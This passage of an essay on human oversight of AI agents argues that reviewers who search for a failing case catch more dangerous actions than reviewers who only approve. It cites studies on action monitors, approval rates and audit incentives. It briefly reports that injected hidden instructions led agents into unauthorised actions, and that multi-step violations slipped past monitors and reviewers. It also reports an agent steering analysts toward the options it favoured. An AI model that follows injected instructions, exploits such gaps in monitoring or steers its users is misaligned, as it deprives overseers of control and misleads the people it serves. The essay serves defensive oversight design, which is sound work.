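3. She finds a phone customer who ordered last week. The last-login field is blank because this customer has never logged in.
4. She runs the script on the copy. It treats the blank as a very old date and deletes the account.

She reports the account number, and anyone can repeat the run. If she finds nothing, she has to record which accounts she tried, what happened to each, and what she did not check, such as accounts the shop took over from another company. Reporting "nothing found" is then at least as much work as objecting.

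The claim being tested has to come from what the user wants, because a general warning about risky actions is a poor substitute. Hossain and colleagues found this with an automatic monitor that compares an agent's actions with the user's instructions. It caught 69 of 80 violations that became apparent only over several steps. When the researchers removed this comparison, the monitor caught 30, and its false alerts rose from five to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A human reviewer who doesn't know what the user has forbidden would have the same problem.

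Having a colleague do the search should help because people reject a wrong idea more readily when it isn't their own. The written record helps whoever has to judge her work. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that an approval without reasons looks the same whether or not the approver thought about it. He proposes that every important choice come with the condition that would have reversed it, stated so that someone else can test it. For the shop, that could be "stop if the list of accounts to delete includes anyone with an order since this date three years ago". He presents his examples, mostly from his own projects, as illustrations, so they don't show that such records help people catch more faults.

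### How much must a miss cost?

The figures in this example are assumed, except for the 13.6%. An agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. People who approve the actions catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, or about three. People who search for a counterexample catch 60%, or 12, but also wrongly flag 2% of the 9,980 harmless actions, or about 200.

If approval raises no false alarms and we ignore the reviewers' time, the search stops about nine additional dangerous actions but raises 200 false alarms. It is worthwhile if one miss does more harm than about 22 false alarms. If a false alarm wastes half an hour, a miss has to waste more than 11 hours of work. Deleting the accounts of active customers could easily waste that much, but a badly formatted report probably wouldn't.

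The result depends heavily on how rare dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Extra ones the search catches | False alarms | False alarms that one miss must outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 93 | 196 | 2 |
| 20 | 9 | 200 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 200 | 215 |

A detection rate of 60% is plausible for people who expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, describes a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect some. Over more than 40,000 plays, the average player caught two thirds of the threats. But 60% may be too high for real work, where threats are much rarer.

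The 2% false-alarm rate is more doubtful. In Wauters's game, 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Hossain and colleagues' participants rejected 8% of harmless requests with the most basic prompt and 14% with the screen that helped them catch the most unsafe ones. At 14%, the search in the illustration would raise about 1,400 false alarms, and a miss would have to be worse than about 150 of them for the search to be worthwhile. A reviewer who must produce a failing case may raise fewer false alarms, because she can run the script and drop a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

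The biggest omission is the time a search takes. At ten minutes per action, searching all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700 hours, most of a working year, so an automatic check has to handle the routine actions first.

Suppose the check flags 89% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's classifier did, and 4% of the harmless ones. People then examine about 417 actions, which takes 70 hours. About one in 23 of these is dangerous, up from one in 500, and people search better when targets are more common. At the same rates as before, they find a fault in 11 of the 18 dangerous actions they see and raise only eight false alarms.

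But if people release every flagged action when the search finds nothing, they release seven dangerous actions that the check had caught. Even after a search finds nothing, someone should therefore have to explain why the check was wrong before overruling it.

### What a search cannot settle

After the search, someone still has to decide whether the action goes ahead, and that person should not be the employee who wants to run the script. The weaknesses of approval could return at this point, as the low-prevalence effect did in the two-step visual search. If the reviewer has found an account that the script wrongly deletes, there is little left to decide. If she has found nothing, the decision still requires judgement, but the person making it can read what she tried and ask her to search further.

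Some approvals are matters of consent or preference, which a counterexample can't settle. For example, whether an agent may tell a user's colleagues that he is travelling depends on what he wants them to know. The user should make these decisions, but asking for his approval doesn't guarantee that he does. In a trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. Since the assignment was random, the analysts can't have agreed so often just because the agent had picked the better option.

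A company that rewards reviewers for finding faults may get many reports of trivial ones. In Hong and Shields (2022), *How Do Reward Versus Penalty Framed Incentives Affect Diagnostic Performance in Auditing?*, people judged by appearance whether each of 100 bags was mislabelled and decided whether to pay for a test. Some earned rewards for good decisions, while others faced equivalent penalties for bad ones. Those working for rewards ordered more tests, but mostly of bags with correct labels, so they raised more false alarms without finding more mislabelled bags. Everyone had an incentive, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without one.

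Paying reviewers only for discoveries also makes an honest "nothing found" look like wasted time. *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues, 2019) found that people evaluating audit staff rewarded those whose scepticism uncovered an error, but penalised those who had been just as sceptical and found none. The researchers tried to correct this and failed. A company could instead judge reviewers by their records, how many seeded faults they find and how many false alarms they raise, though its managers might still be tempted to judge by results.

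Agents may also act too quickly and too often for anyone to search for counterexamples, but automatic enforcement can take over much of this work. Hossain and colleagues gave two agents tasks containing hidden instructions meant to mislead them. When nothing blocked their actions, the agents carried out unauthorised actions in 52 and 58 of 120 runs. When a monitor could block actions, these numbers fell to 6 and 7, though each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. When the monitor had only a partial record of what an agent had done, it also blocked actions it couldn't assess, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 77%. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing such uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what information is missing.

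A company can also isolate an agent's tools in a sandbox so that they can't do serious damage. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability.

Checking one action at a time may miss harm that builds up over several steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because reviewing an agent's output does not reliably catch its errors and nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. A reviewer can search a whole sequence for a counterexample if the claim being tested covers the whole sequence. "No customer's address leaves the company during this task" gives a reviewer a reason to look at earlier steps, while "this email is safe to send" may not. But even Hossain and colleagues' best screen didn't help when a violation depended on links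 between several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with it, the same number as with a full log.

### Who is responsible?

When work is divided, everyone may assume that somebody else is looking for problems. Three of Braz and colleagues' uninstructed participants said that finding the MD5 flaw was not their job, and one of them expected a separate security assessment. A person given a written claim to test is responsible for that claim but not for dangers outside it, so someone else has to be responsible for whether it was the right claim to test.

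A reviewer can't take responsibility for an action she can't examine. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of a computational biology laboratory, concludes that overseers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, be able to control it, and step in before a small error becomes a serious failure. It argues that the companies that build and deploy agents share responsibility for making this possible.

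### Making people think before they agree

Cognitive forcing, a milder change than replacing approvals, interrupts people so they think before accepting a machine's advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some people had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

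People followed wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed demanding thinking.

Cognitive forcing makes people pause, but it doesn't tell them what to look for. That may limit its effect, since making people wait in visual search tasks didn't stop them from missing rare targets. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends forcing steps for high-impact actions, along with a justification in the person's own words. Asking for a failing case demands more than asking for a justification, because a person can write a sensible justification for an approval without looking for anything that could go wrong.

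More recent experiments suggest that people need something they can check. Lumbroso cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether these were right or wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Extra information also added to the workload of Hossain and colleagues' participants, who rated it at about 27 out of 100 with the simplest prompt and 43 with the most helpful one.

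### What oversight rules ask for

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He concluded that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe and let the institutions that adopt them shift the blame to the overseer. Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could use the algorithm.

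The results from Anthropic's testers and analysts fit Green's first conclusion, although he wrote about governments, not coding agents. Giving people the power to overrule a system also doesn't ensure that they use it well. Lumbroso discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in ways that varied by race. The rules didn't require judges to give reasons that would have let others check individual decisions, and researchers saw the pattern only when they analysed many cases together.

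Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The high-risk category includes many systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, but an ordinary coding agent would not usually belong to it. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
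- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system.

Noticing unexpected behaviour is closer to searching for a counterexample than to giving an approval. But the article doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch, or require anyone to measure this by planting errors.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. But if two people each caught 13.6% of errors independently, together they would catch only about 25%.

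### Which actions are worth searching?

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. The usefulness of searching for a counterexample also depends on whether a single case could prove the action wrong.

| Kind of action | Example | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Routine and easy to undo | Editing a file with a saved earlier version | An automatic check decides |
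| A matter of preference or consent | Telling colleagues that the user is travelling | The user approves or refuses |
| Hard to undo, with a claim that one case could refute | Deleting unused accounts | A colleague searches, and the person responsible decides |
| Hard to undo, and nobody can search it properly | Running unfamiliar code on a live database | The action waits until the agent has a copy to work on or narrower access |

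An action can belong to more than one row. For example, a user might have to consent to the agent sharing a document, while a colleague checks the document for private data.

For the third row, the reviewer needs enough knowledge to recognise a fault and enough time to look for one before the action takes effect. The shop's reviewer can find the phone customers only if she knows that they exist and can run the script on a copy. The company also has to limit the number of these searches so that people can do each one properly.

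The company should also measure the detection rate by planting faulty scripts among the real ones. If reviewers find only three of 20, they are doing about as well as Anthropic's testers did by clicking "yes" or "no". Restricting what the agent can delete would then help more than asking reviewers to be more careful.
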